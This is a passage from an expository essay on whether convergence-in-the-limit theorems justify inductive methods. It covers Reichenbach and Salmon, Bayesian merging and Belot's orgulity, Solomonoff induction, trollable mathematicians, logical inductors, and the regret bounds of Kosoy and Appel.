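The imaginary balls matter less and less as real draws accumulate, so the rival rule converges to the limit whenever Reichenbach's does. We can get any estimate strictly between 0 and 100 percent from any finite sample by changing the number and colours of the imaginary balls. Convergence therefore gives us no reason to prefer an estimate of 30 percent to one of 89.9 percent after a thousand draws.

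In *On Vindicating Induction* (1963), Wesley Salmon tried to exclude the rivals by adding two requirements. The normalizing conditions require estimates to behave like proportions, so that the estimates for "red" and "not red" add up to one. Linguistic invariance requires that estimates not depend on the language used to describe the data. A rule that adds one imaginary ball for every colour word violates linguistic invariance. After three red balls in ten draws, it estimates 4/12 for red if the words are "red" and "not red", but 4/13 if they are "red", "blue" and "other".

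This counts against rules whose starting guess depends on the vocabulary. It counts less against the rule with a million imaginary balls, which can assign the 90 percent to redness itself, whatever the language.

Even Reichenbach's rule needs a restriction on the predicates we use. Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things that are green if first examined before a certain date, and to things that are blue otherwise. If we examine 999 green emeralds before that date, all of them are also grue. The rule then projects both that all emeralds are green and that all are grue, but these projections disagree about every emerald first examined later. Salmon argued that the rule avoids this contradiction if we suitably restrict the predicates. If later emeralds are also green, the rule still converges for both predicates, because the estimate for "grue" eventually falls towards zero.

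Salmon wrote in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction* that Reichenbach's arguments had not persuaded most other philosophers. By adding conditions to repair those arguments, Salmon effectively conceded that convergence alone can't single out a rule. These conditions have to single it out, and they apply directly to finite samples.

### Reasoners who are sure they will agree

The rival rule is also what a Bayesian would use if she began fairly sure that about 90 percent of the balls were red. Critics have long objected that Bayesians' conclusions depend too much on their starting beliefs. One answer is that evidence eventually leads Bayesians with different starting beliefs to similar conclusions.

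The 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins, from the paper that Kosoy cited in her defence, makes this precise. Let P and Q be two probability distributions over infinite sequences of data, and suppose that Q gives probability zero to every event to which P gives probability zero. Then, with probability one according to Q,

sup over A of | P(A | x₁…xₙ) − Q(A | x₁…xₙ) | → 0 as n → ∞,

where A ranges over all events, including events in the distant future. In words: if P doesn't rule out anything that Q takes seriously, someone who believes Q is certain that the two sets of opinions will merge.

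A Bayesian who starts with no view about the urn and one who starts by expecting 90 percent red satisfy this condition in both directions, so each is certain that they will come to agree. But after the first thousand draws in the table, one puts the probability that the next ball is red at about 30 percent and the other at about 90 percent. The theorem gives no time by which this gap must close.

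*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) reports a second complaint, found in John Earman's book *Bayes or Bust?* and several other works. The complaint is that such theorems show only that a Bayesian assigns probability zero to her own failure, which does not guarantee that she will succeed. Someone who starts out certain that a coin lands heads a third of the time is also certain that her opinion will match the truth, but she may be wrong.

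Keeping an open mind isn't enough for the reasoner, either. Belot cites a 1963 theorem by David Freedman about chance processes with infinitely many possible outcomes. For any two hypotheses about the chances, there is a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first, yet updating that prior on data produced by the first leads to near certainty in the second. This can't happen with finitely many outcomes.

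Belot's own argument uses a simpler question. An agent sees an infinite sequence of bits one at a time and has to judge whether it is periodic. Suppose she gives a probability of one half to the bits being fair coin tosses and spreads the other half over a list of the periodic sequences, with 90 percent of that half on the first, which is all zeros, 9 percent on the second, and so on. After 20 zeros, she is more than 99.999 percent sure that the sequence is periodic. If an opponent then chooses each bit to contradict the most probable periodic sequence that still fits, ten bits are enough to bring her below 50 percent. The opponent can then follow one of the remaining periodic sequences until she is confident again, and repeat both steps forever.

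She never settles on an answer to such a sequence, yet she assigns probability zero to the set of all sequences on which she fails. Belot proves that if no finite amount of data can close an agent's mind, the sequences on which she fails are typical in a topological sense. This sense can be explained with a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of bits to a sequence. A set of sequences is negligible if the second player can always keep the resulting sequence out of it. The set on which the agent succeeds is negligible because the second player can always add a block that changes her mind twice. Belot calls the agent's unavoidable confidence that she will succeed *orgulity*, an old word for pride.

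*Pride and Probability* (2024) stresses that this notion of typicality is topological, not probabilistic. The two can conflict badly. If we toss a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads approaches one half with probability one. But the set of sequences in which this happens is topologically negligible, because on each turn the second player can add enough heads to push the proportion above 90 percent. Belot's result therefore shows that there are many ways to fail, in the topological sense, but not that failure is likely.

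Another reply is to give up *countable additivity*, the standard rule that the probability that one of a list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities, even if the list is infinite. Adam Elga's *Bayesian Humility* (2016) points out that the argument has no force against Bayesians who reject this rule. Suppose someone gives probability one half each to "all ravens are black" and "a non-black raven will turn up", but zero to the first non-black raven turning up at any particular observation. Seeing black ravens then never changes these probabilities. If all ravens are black, she stays at one half forever, and she knows in advance that this has a 50 percent chance of happening.

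This agent can admit that she may fail, but she is a worse learner. In *Deceptive Credences*, Gong et al. argue that the "modest" opinions that Elga proposed, and that Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proposed in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019), can be deceptive, converging to certainty in a false hypothesis.

The complaint about self-certainty applies only partly to Solomonoff's theorem. The theorem's probabilities come from the distribution that actually generates the data, and it holds for every computable distribution, whatever weight M gives that distribution. If the data follow a computable sequence, any countably additive mixture that gives every computable sequence a positive weight will eventually assign that sequence a probability close to 1. Only an uncomputable sequence could keep the mixture's probability of periodicity fluctuating. But this advantage depends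 on the mixture being uncomputable.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that defenders of Solomonoff induction can't both appeal to convergence to dismiss the choice of machine and rely on computable approximations to M, because the approximations don't always converge.

The reason goes back to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor P, there is a sequence that P never learns. The next bit is 0 whenever P gives 1 a probability of at least one half, and 1 otherwise, so P never gives the correct bit a probability above one half. An algorithm can generate this sequence by running P. If P is a program of 1,000 bits, the sequence therefore has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, and M makes only about 1,000 mistakes on it.

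Let Q be a second computable predictor that gives 99.9 percent of its weight to P and 0.1 percent to Putnam's sequence. The two predictors' forecasts for the first bit differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Suppose the data then follow the sequence. Each bit at least halves the weight Q gives to P relative to the weight it gives to the sequence. After 20 bits, and from then on, Q gives the correct next bit a probability above 99.9 percent, while P still gives it at most 50 percent. Neth discusses this kind of *polarization*, in which two reasoners disagree more as they share more evidence.

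Both predictors could also be very good approximations to M at first. For any finite number of bits, some computable predictor agrees with M as closely as we like, because it can have a finite table of M's forecasts built in. We can add such a table to both P and Q and start Putnam's construction where the table ends. Close agreement with M over the first billion bits therefore doesn't guarantee that two approximations will ever merge. (No general procedure can produce the tables, but each of them exists.)

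The defender must therefore appeal either to M, where the merging theorem holds but nobody can compute the forecasts, or to computable predictors, where merging may fail. (Strictly, the theorem applies to versions of M rescaled so that their probabilities sum to one.) Neth also points out that merging in the long run does not remove subjectivity in the short run. Even someone who could compute M would have to choose a universal machine before making her first forecast.

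The dilemma doesn't affect every reason for using an approximation. If someone knows that the data come from one of a million particular distributions, a computable mixture of those distributions has its own total error bound. But she is then relying on her knowledge of the data rather than on the claim that all reasonable starting points lead to the same predictions.

### Guarantees that restrict a finite stretch

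Premise 2 is true of the logical induction criterion, since prices that satisfy the criterion still satisfy it after any change to finitely many days, but it is false of a stated bound on total errors. A predictor that makes at most 1,000 mistakes is right at least 999,000 times in its first million steps, and anyone who has counted 1,000 mistakes knows there will be no more.

The bound rules out nothing before step 1,001, so someone who stops earlier is no better off than with a pure limit guarantee. For an unknown program of up to one megabyte, Solomonoff's bound allows about 8 million mistakes, so someone who will see only a million bits learns nothing from it about how many forecasts will be right.

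LIA's bound on each trader's winnings is similar. It holds for one algorithm with particular weights, and it restricts prices only once a trader could have won more than the bound allows. The four-step argument therefore doesn't apply to everything we can prove about M or LIA, but it does apply to theorems that rely only on the logical induction criterion and to the theorems on asymptotic optimality for agents.

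### Convergence as a minimum

Formal learning theory, the branch of philosophy and computer science that compares methods by how they converge to the truth, gives a different answer. In this theory, convergence is a minimum standard. A method that fails to converge when convergence is possible is defective, but a method that converges may still be bad. Lin names Kevin Kelly among the theory's pioneers. Lin accepts that inquiry is finite, and uses an infinite sequence of data only to describe the evidence an inquirer would have after n observations, for each n.

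In the hard raven problem, where a white raven may stay hidden forever, no method converges in every world, so Lin asks what else we could require and uses three standards:

- **Almost everywhere:** among the worlds in which a given answer is true, the exceptions are negligible. Whatever the inquirer has seen so far, some further observations would rule out all of them.
- **Maximal domain:** no other method finds the truth in all the same worlds and in others as well.
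- **Stability:** once the method gives the true answer, it never drops it.

The hidden-raven worlds are negligible among the worlds with a non-black raven, because seeing one such raven would rule them all out. The ordinary method is for the inquirer to answer "yes, all ravens are black" until they see a non-black raven. This method therefore converges almost everywhere.

But a perverse method also converges almost everywhere. Suppose an inquirer who sees ravens and other objects is asked whether all ravens are black. She answers "no" for as long as she has seen only black ravens, and switches to the ordinary method once she sees anything else, even a shoe. If all ravens are black, she is wrong until she switches, but she fails to converge to the right answer only in the world where she never sees anything but black ravens.

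If a method converges almost everywhere and is stable, meaning that it never drops a true answer, then it can't answer "no" to whether all ravens are black before the inquirer has seen a non-black raven. Suppose it did answer "no" after 1,000 black ravens. To converge almost everywhere, it must switch to "yes" on some continuation without a non-black raven, since otherwise it would fail in too many of the worlds where all ravens are black. Say it switches after 5,000 observations. The inquirer could make the same 5,000 observations in a world that also contains a white raven she hasn't seen. In that world "no" was true, so the method violated stability by dropping it.

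This restricts every finite stage, and it follows from standards about how a method converges. Premise 2 is therefore false of the combined standards, even though they contain no rate. Lin also proves the more general result that, among methods that converge almost everywhere, the stable ones are exactly those that follow a version of Ockham's razor. Under this version, a method accepts a hypothesis only if it is no more complicated than the data require, and keeps it until the data refute it.

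The three standards still allow a method that declines to answer for the first 10^100 observations and then follows the ordinary method, because it converges in the same worlds and never drops a true answer. They also allow a method that answers "yes" for the first 10^100 observations even if the inquirer saw a white raven on the first day, because stability penalizes only the loss of a *true* answer. Excluding this second method requires a further rule against accepting hypotheses that the data have already refuted. Lin's framework has room for such rules, since he claims only that the best methods must meet *at least* these standards.

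The Bayesian version also leaves room for delay. Lin shows that a prior that meets the corresponding standards never gives "no" a probability above one half until a non-black raven appears. In his example, the prior gives "yes" a probability of one half, and under "no" each observation has a one in three chance of being a non-black raven. If none appears in n observations, the probability of "yes" is

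1 / (1 + (2/3)ⁿ),

which is about 98 percent after ten. If we change the chance of a non-black raven under "no" from one in three to one in 10^100, the prior still meets the standards. But after a billion billion observations, it gives "yes" a probability that is barely above one half.

Lin's argument also needs the premise that a stricter mode of convergence is better. He motivates stability with Plato's remark in the *Meno* that true opinions are worth little until we tie them down. Someone who cares only about the answer on day 1,000 could reply that losing a truth on day 5,000 doesn't matter to her. The argument also depends on which question is being asked. If the inquirer also asks whether all the ravens she will see in future are black, no method converges almost everywhere, and Lin's account provides no recommendation.

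### A reason that falls short of a guarantee

Another way to resist premise 3 is to point out that a fact can be compatible with every outcome and still be evidence for one of them. Suppose researchers have proposed twenty forecasting methods and proved that ten converge. Eight of those ten forecast well in their first thousand steps, and so do two of the other ten. If someone proposes a similar method, learning that it converges should raise our confidence that it will forecast well in its first thousand steps from 50 percent to about 80 percent.

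So premise 3 is false if it means that a limit theorem can never be relevant evidence. But the evidence in this example comes from the record of methods that people have devised. The theorem would also hold for a method designed to fail for a thousand steps. It is also hard to see how we could build such a record for universal reasoners, because nobody can run M or AIXI, and LIA is far too slow to test on interesting questions.

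## Which failures a limit result rules out

Limit theorems may be more useful for rejecting methods than for trusting them. If a learner's error e_n does not converge to zero, then

∃ε > 0 ∀N ∃n ≥ N: e_n > ε.

A learner fails to converge if, for some fixed ε > 0, it makes errors larger than ε infinitely often. A proof of convergence rules out only this, so the learner could still make errors that large for 10^100 steps before they stop.

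A proof that a method converges is weak evidence for the method, while a proof that it doesn't converge shows that running it longer will never make it converge. But failing to converge is a tail property too, so a method can fail to converge and still do well for a long time. A learner that pulls the bad lever at every power of two never converges, yet it loses only 20 points in a million steps. Negative results tend to be more informative partly because of how people prove them. A proof of convergence can work by contradiction, without showing when the error becomes small. A proof that a method fails usually describes a situation in which it fails, and we can then check how soon the failure starts.

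### True theorems in a misleading order

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski considers a reasoner with a computable probability distribution over the sentences of arithmetic. The distribution respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and gives no theorem a probability of zero. Whenever the reasoner sees a proof, it updates on the proved sentence by Bayes' rule. Demski shows that someone who chooses which theorems to present (the "troll") can push the probability of an unsettled sentence as high or as low as they like without presenting anything false. He credits the proof for this version mainly to Scott Garrabrant.

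The troll needs a theorem t that the reasoner doubts when it assumes x, meaning that P(t | x) ≤ 1/2. Such a theorem always exists, because otherwise every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given x and every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2. We could then use these probabilities to separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no algorithm can do.

The troll can use the self-referring program from the proof of that impossibility as an example. Suppose the program outputs 1 exactly when the reasoner, given x, assigns a probability of at most one half to "this program outputs 1". Then whether or not the program outputs 1, the reasoner assigns the provable answer a probability of at most one half.

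The troll now proves "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is. This eliminates the cases in which x is true and t is false, and leaves all the cases in which x is false. If x starts at 50 percent and P(t | x) is one half, the weight of x falls from 50 to 25 while the weight of "not x" stays at 50, so the probability of x falls to one third. To raise the probability of x again, the troll finds a theorem u that the reasoner doubts given "not x", and proves "not x implies u".

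| Theorems shown | Weight of x | Weight of "not x" | Probability of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| "x implies t" | 25 | 50 | 33% |
| A second of this form | 12.5 | 50 | 20% |
| A third | 6.25 | 50 | 11% |
| Six of the form "not x implies u" | 6.25 | 0.78 | 89% |
| Six more of the form "x implies t" | 0.098 | 0.78 | 11% |

If nobody ever proves or refutes x, this can go on forever. Demski's real-life parallel is the Banach–Tarski theorem, which uses the axiom of choice to cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this result hard to believe may come to doubt the axiom.

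The same trick works on sentences that will be proved later, so the reasoner can be almost certain of the wrong answer until the proof arrives. This failure to converge therefore matters even if beliefs about sentences that nobody will ever settle do not, and it shows up within a handful of updates. Demski worries less about malicious trolls than about mathematicians who mislead themselves by choosing which proofs to look for.

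One idea for stopping a reasoner's beliefs from swinging forever was to have it update on the fact that a statement t is provable, instead of on t itself. It has been proved that the beliefs of such a reasoner can still swing forever. Another suggestion, from a discussion at MIRI, was that the reasoner should take into account how someone chose the proofs. Similarly, if a person shows us balls from a pit, what we conclude about the colours in the pit should depend on whether that person is picking at random.

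### A prior that cannot be trolled

*An Untrollable Mathematician* presents Sam Eisenstat's solution to the problem, which uses an idea of this kind. It starts with a distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability. The reasoner imagines that nature draws sentences from μ one at a time, skips any that, by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", contradict those already announced, and announces the rest. When a proof arrives, the reasoner updates on the proved sentence being the next one announced, not merely on its being true.

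As long as the announcements so far have not settled x, the next one could be x itself or its negation. The probability of x therefore always satisfies

μ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − μ(not x).

If μ gives x and its negation 1 percent each, no sequence of theorems can push the probability of x below 1 percent or above 99 percent.

The probability of x also converges. For any tolerance, there is a finite set of sentences, including x, so large that nature would almost certainly draw x before any sentence outside the set. The sentences in the set can be assigned true and false in only finitely many ways, so after some day the announcements stop ruling any out. From then on, a new theorem about a sentence outside the set barely changes the probability of x, because the reasoner expects nature to settle x before drawing that sentence. The limit depends only on which sentences nature eventually announces,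 not on their order. As usual, the proof doesn't bound how long convergence takes.

A commenter on Demski's hand-drawn version of the result, *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, pointed out that the bounds guarantee little. The probabilities in μ add up to one, so fewer than 100 sentences can have more than 1 percent. For every other sentence, the lower bound is 1 percent or less, and for nearly all sentences the two bounds allow swings from almost zero to almost one. If μ(x) is one in a billion, for example, the odds can start even and halve about 30 times before reaching the lower bound. Another commenter noted that the reasoner never learns that a troll is choosing the theorems, and that after a thousand chosen to mislead it, it still expects the next one to be a random draw.

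Eisenstat's prior thus avoids a failure that affects a whole family of methods, which is a good reason to prefer it to them. But this does little to justify trusting the probability it gives to a particular long conjecture this year.

### Why a logical inductor's prices settle

A logical inductor can't be trolled forever either. Its prices don't come from updating a fixed distribution, so Demski's theorem doesn't apply, and any endless swing would give some trader a way to make money. If the price of x kept moving between 11 and 89 cents, as in the table, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 11 cents and sell it at 89, making 78 cents each time without having to predict when the price would turn.

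In general, if the price of x doesn't converge, there are numbers p and ε such that the price is below p − ε infinitely often and above p + ε infinitely often. The trader's program contains both numbers. In Garrabrant and colleagues' proof, the trader's orders have to change gradually with the price, so it starts buying a little below p and reaches its full order at p − ε. The trader also has to limit its risk. If it bought 10 shares in one cycle, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after, it would profit every time, but its possible losses would grow without limit, so it wouldn't count as exploiting the market.

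Their trader therefore never holds more than one share. If it holds H shares, it buys at most 1 − H when the price is low and sells at most H when the price is high. Its cash after n days is at least

−p + (ε/2) · (number of shares traded so far).

The trader buys and sells one share in every full price swing, so endless swings would make its cash grow without limit while it never risked more than a dollar. A logical inductor doesn't allow this, so its prices converge.

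This argument does not depend on the order of the proofs. LIA meets the logical induction criterion for every deductive process. That includes a troll that follows an algorithm and reads each day's prices before choosing the next day's theorems, because LIA's prices are computable.

LIA's bound on winnings also limits the number of price swings. A trader that starts with a dollar, spends half its money on shares at 11 cents and sells them at 89 cents multiplies its money by about 4.5 each time the price rises. If LIA weighted traders by program length, the bound for a 100-bit trader would allow about 47 such rises after the trader joined the market. With LIA's original list, it would allow more than 10^29. Neither bound determines when the last rise happens.

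### A target that no algorithm approaches

Some limit results rule out a proposal altogether, because two desirable limit properties conflict. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, drew up a wish-list for probabilities on logical sentences and proved that some probability distributions satisfy all of it. One wish was that examples should be able to confirm a general claim. They based this on a condition from the logician Haim Gaifman, which for claims about whole numbers reads

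P( for every n, ψ(n) ) = lim P( ψ(1) and ψ(2) and … and ψ(n) ) as n → ∞.

Under this condition, a reasoner who has checked every even number would be certain of Goldbach's conjecture, if it is true.

According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that if a computable reasoner becomes certain of true general claims in this way, and also meets some plausible coherence conditions, it must in the limit give arbitrarily low probabilities to some short true sentences. These sentences have a more complicated form, beginning "for every a there is a b". An example is "this program halts on every input", which means that for every input there is a number of steps after which the program stops.

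We can see why by considering programs that may run forever. Suppose a program never halts on input 7. Then "after any number of steps, it is still running on input 7" is a true general claim, so its probability goes to 1. By coherence, the probability of "it halts on every input" goes to 0. Now suppose that this second sentence ended up with probability above 1 percent for every program that does halt on all inputs. We could then watch the reasoner's probabilities and guess "always halts" whenever the current value was above half a percent. For every program, this guess would be wrong only finitely often. But a classical theorem of computability theory shows that no algorithm can decide which programs always halt, even if it may revise its answer any finite number of times. So some programs that always halt must end up below 1 percent, and the same argument works for any other threshold.

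Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that the probabilities proposed by Hutter and his coauthors have no computable approximation. No algorithm approaches them at any speed, so a faster computer or a cleverer implementation wouldn't help. This is much worse than with Solomonoff's M, which an algorithm can approach, though at an unknown speed.

Logical inductors give up the other of the conflicting properties. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable, the price of each instance goes to $1 while the price of the conjecture converges to less than $1. No computable method can have all the properties in question, so before counting this permanent failure against a method, we should ask whether the method could have avoided it and what it would have had to give up.

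### When the forbidden failure is harmless

In the 2017 thread, Rob granted that the logical induction criterion might serve as a sanity check that exposes bad algorithms, though it is too weak to show that an algorithm is good. But he doubted even this, suggesting that an algorithm might need the failures the criterion forbids in order to perform well or quickly in finite time. He didn't claim that this was likely, only that nobody would know until someone had developed practical algorithms along these lines.

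A contributor to the same research community who signs as Diffractor found that prices that never change can't meet the criterion, even when they seem to have no fault. Suppose the deductive process never proves anything about an infinite string of bits. Exactly one of the 2^m sentences that give the first m bits is true, so their prices should add up to a dollar, and at least one costs 2^(−m) dollars or less. A trader goes through the sentences for m = 1, then m = 2, and so on. Each day it sells what it bought the day before and spends a dollar on the next sentence.

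Because prices never change, the trader always gets its dollar back and is never down by more than a dollar. When it reaches the cheapest 20-bit sentence, its dollar buys at least 1,048,576 shares, which are worth over a million dollars in a world where that sentence is true. Longer sentences can yield even more, so the possible values of its holdings have no upper bound, and by definition it exploits the market.

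Someone who announced a logical inductor's limiting prices from the first day would price every theorem at a dollar and every refutable sentence at zero. Those prices would still fail the criterion, because they never change. Yet the trader never collects its million, because it sells the shares for a dollar the next day. Diffractor took this as a sign that the criterion is too strong, since it restricts how prices approach the limit as well as the limit itself. One proposed repair was to count a trader's unbounded gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability.

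Someone later replied that the problem is minor, citing unpublished work, mostly by Eisenstat, on a weaker criterion that constant prices can satisfy. A method that meets the weaker criterion for *every* deductive process, they said, also meets the original one. The two criteria would then differ only for prices tailored to one particular deductive process, which amounts to knowing its results in advance. The commenter thought the 2016 paper should have concentrated on this universal version. They stated the theorem from memory and said it might need further assumptions. When someone asked later, it was still not written up. Nobody could have computed the limiting prices in Diffractor's example, and if the theorem is right, the example does not show that the original criterion excludes any generally useful method.

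Speed is a more serious problem for the criterion as a sanity check. Suppose that both the deductive process and the reasoner's daily prices take only polynomial time to compute. For each day n, take the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". A polynomial-time trader can calculate the price in advance, so it knows whether the sentence is true. If the price is below 50 cents, it buys a share of a true sentence, and otherwise it sells a share of a false one. Either way, it gains at least 50 cents once the deductive process settles the sentence, and can then bet again. (Continuity doesn't protect the reasoner, because the trader's order is a number that it has worked out beforehand and doesn't react to the announced price.)

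If the deductive process is quick to run, every reasoner that sets its prices in polynomial time is exploitable and so fails the criterion. Rob's guess was therefore correct about speed. LIA passes only because its prices take too long for any of its traders to calculate. But losing to a trader with more computing time is little evidence of bad reasoning. A criterion restricted to faster traders could still expose an algorithm that loses to traders with less computing time than it has.

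For agents, a limit property can rule out a failure that is better than the alternative. In the hallway with two doors, waiting forever is not asymptotically optimal, but it has a higher expected value than risking a door. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem on exploring agents extends the problem well beyond that example.

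## Whether limit results lead to results with rates

Kosoy's main defence of logical induction in the 2017 thread was that a limit theorem that implies nothing about the next thousand steps could still be worth proving if it helps people find theorems that do. She granted that the criterion is too weak by itself, but regarded the non-trivial proof that something meets it as a necessary first step. She also expected the construction in the proof to have stronger properties that nobody had formulated yet. Her precedent was Bayesian inference, which has stronger properties than the merging of opinions.

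She made one fairly specific prediction, about a forecaster of bits and a pattern that confines the probability of a 1 to some interval at each step. If the pattern is real, the distances between the forecasts and the interval should have a cumulative bound, like those in online learning, that depends on the pattern's prior weight.

Alex thought the precedents were too favorable. An algorithm that takes n^12 steps is useless in practice but still encouraging, because people often find faster versions of such algorithms. An exponential-time algorithm gives no such encouragement when the problem is known to have no polynomial-time solution. Alex considered logical induction closer to the second case, because no algorithm can compute how long its prices take to settle.

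Rob accepted that ideas from the construction, such as combining many traders into one, might lead to good practical algorithms. But he said that if he had seen the construction first and the limit theorem afterwards, the theorem would not have made him any more optimistic.

### What an ordering adds

Rob thought that performance in finite time depends mostly on having a good order of hypotheses, which a limit theorem doesn't depend on. A simple version of structural risk minimization, the example both sides used, shows the effect of this order.

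Suppose a learner has n independent examples and a list of rules, and gives rule k a weight w_k, with all the weights adding up to at most one. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule on the list satisfies

true error ≤ error on the examples + √( ( ln(1/w_k) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2n) ).

The proof is short. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, the chance that rule k breaks this limit is at most δ · w_k. Adding up these chances over the whole list gives at most δ. The learner then picks the rule with the smallest right-hand side, which balances a good fit against a late place on the list. (With classes of rules instead of single rules, the penalty depends on the VC dimension as well.)

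Suppose w_k = 1/(k(k+1)), δ = 0.05 and the learner has 10,000 examples. The penalty is about 2 percentage points for rule 10 and 15 points for rule 10^100. For rule 10^10,000 it exceeds 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. If we shuffled the list, the learner would still approach the error of the best rule in the limit, but it might need an astronomical number of examples to get close to the error of a rule that had been tenth.

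The formula holds for every order and still has an explicit rate, because the bound includes the rule's weight. This addresses Rob's worry that without a fixed order, we can prove only what holds for the worst orders. A pure limit theorem leaves out the weights, so it is the same for a sensible list and a shuffled one.

LIA's bound on each trader's winnings does contain the trader's weight. But structural risk minimization also assumes independent examples, and this assumption turns a weight into a number of examples.

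### Patterns that describe only part of the data

Kosoy's prediction was about her own version of the market. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) adapts the logical induction construction to sequences of observations. An *incomplete model* is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. The model is true if the set contains the real distribution, but it doesn't specify which member that is.

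One example is the earlier pattern in which every second bit repeats the one before. In another, each of three possible observations has a probability of at least 10 percent at every step. This holds for any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30 percent of the time. Several incomplete models can be true at once.

The main theorem shows that, for any countable collection of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability one, to every true model in the collection. The theorem gives no rate for this convergence. The forecasts cover the whole future, not just the next observation, though the paper's distance measure can give less weight to later observations.

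The proof uses a set of gamblers for each model. If the model is true and the forecast disagrees with it, their bets must have an expected profit of at least a fixed positive fraction of the amount at risk. Some bets take a long time to settle because the forecasts concern the distant future, so a gambler waits until its earlier bets are nearly settled before betting again. As in LIA, the forecaster sets prices that keep each gambler's winnings bounded.

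The paper proves that, with probability one, the expected profits available from a gambler's strategy have a finite sum over all time. This is close to a total error bound, but the paper gives no upper bound on the sum.

### A market with an explicit bound

Eight years later, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gave such a number for a simpler problem. In each round, an agent chooses an action and sees an outcome. A model assigns to each action a convex set of distributions over outcomes. Nature may pick any distribution from the set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. The sets stay the same from round to round, and each prediction covers only the current outcome.

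Their forecaster is again a market. Each model has a bettor with a share of the total wealth, and the forecaster sets its probabilities so that the total stays the same whatever the outcome. Suppose two bettors each have half the wealth, and one gives heads a probability of 90 percent and the other 50 percent. The market's forecast is about 72 percent. The first bettor's share rises to 57 percent if the coin lands heads and falls to 31 percent if it lands tails. A third bettor, whose model is only that heads has a probability of at least 60 percent, would neither gain nor lose at this forecast, because 72 percent is consistent with its model.

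The error in a round is the squared *Hellinger distance* between the forecast q and the nearest distribution μ that the model allows,

D² = 1 − Σ √( q(o) · μ(o) ), summing over all outcomes o.

For a forecast of 50 percent when the model requires at least 60, this is about 0.005. Appel and Kosoy prove that if there are N models and one of them is true, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

Σ D_t² ≤ ln( 2N/δ ), summing over all rounds t,

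where D_t² is the expected error in round t, given how the agent chooses its action.

We can see why by following the true model's bettor. It starts with a share w = 1/(2N). Let X_t be the factor by which round t multiplies its wealth. The betting rule ensures that, if the model is true, the expected value of 1/X_t is at most 1 − D_t², which is at most e^(−D_t²). Multiplying over the rounds, the quantity

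e^(ΣD_t²) · w / (the bettor's present wealth)

has an expected value of at most 1, so it exceeds 1/δ with a probability of at most δ. The bettor's wealth can never be more than the total, which is 1. Otherwise, then, ΣD_t² is at most ln(1/(wδ)), and this equals ln(2N/δ).

With a million models and δ = 0.01, the total is at most about 19. There are then fewer than 3,800 rounds on which the forecast is 50 percent and the model requires at least 60 percent, however long the market runs. With 2^1000 models the total is about 698, almost the same as Solomonoff's bound for a distribution of 1,000 bits.

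This bound is very close to the one Kosoy predicted in 2017. It is explicit and depends on the model's starting share, but it is cumulative, so it still doesn't determine when the errors occur. If some models start with larger shares than others, the same argument gives ln(1/(wδ)) for a model with share w, so a good ordering of the models helps, as it does in structural risk minimization.

Appel and Kosoy credit the idea of imitating a prediction market to defensive forecasting (an older method in which the forecaster picks probabilities that a gambler can't profit from), logical induction, and Kosoy's 2017 paper. But their bound comes from a new betting rule and an easier problem, and doesn't use either limit theorem. Unlike in LIA, every bet settles in the round it's made, so the bettor can reinvest at once, and all the bettors take part from the start. So Kosoy was right that the construction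 could lead to stronger results, and Rob was right that it could be useful without the limit theorem.

### From forecasts to decisions

An accurate forecast doesn't by itself tell an agent what to do, and incomplete models raise the question of what to compare the agent with. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, compares it with the best reward that it could *guarantee* if it knew the true model. If H(x) is the set of distributions the model allows for action x, this is

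max over x of min over μ in H(x) of the expected reward.

The regret after N rounds is N times this value minus the agent's expected total reward under the worst behaviour of nature that the model allows.

In one of her examples, an agent sets the traffic lights in a small city each day. Residents of one neighbourhood take a steady number of trips on average, but split them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. The split may depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves. The agent has to learn the average total and the average traffic on a crossing road. No fixed distribution describes this traffic, so the usual theory of levers with fixed odds doesn't apply.

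Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret of her algorithm is at most of order

(R/S) · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N + D_Z² · C.

Here D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, D_W is the number of independent linear conditions a hypothesis puts on the average outcome, and C is the range of the rewards. R measures the size of the hypotheses' parameters. S depends on the angle at which the set of averages a hypothesis allows meets the boundary of the set of possible outcomes, and the bound gets worse as this angle shrinks. If there is also a positive gap g, which roughly means that a hypothesis that leads to a bad action makes predictions at least g away from the truth, the regret grows only in proportion to (ln N)/g.

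These bounds need assumptions that the 2017 theorem does not. A model may restrict only the average outcome, and only by linear equations. The reward must be a convex function of the outcome that doesn't change too steeply, and the hypotheses must form a bounded set in a space of finite dimension. Requiring equations excludes many natural models, such as "this action yields at least 0.7 on average" when the agent sees only its reward. Kosoy reports that simple problems with such inequalities often have poor regret bounds. This difficulty doesn't show up in the limit theorem, which covers equations and inequalities alike.

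Her algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data, rather than running a market. It finds the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward and takes that hypothesis's best action until the results allow it to shrink the set substantially. This extends *upper confidence bounds*, a standard method for choosing among levers. The algorithm shares the 2017 paper's description of partial knowledge by convex sets, but the proof doesn't use the limit theorem.

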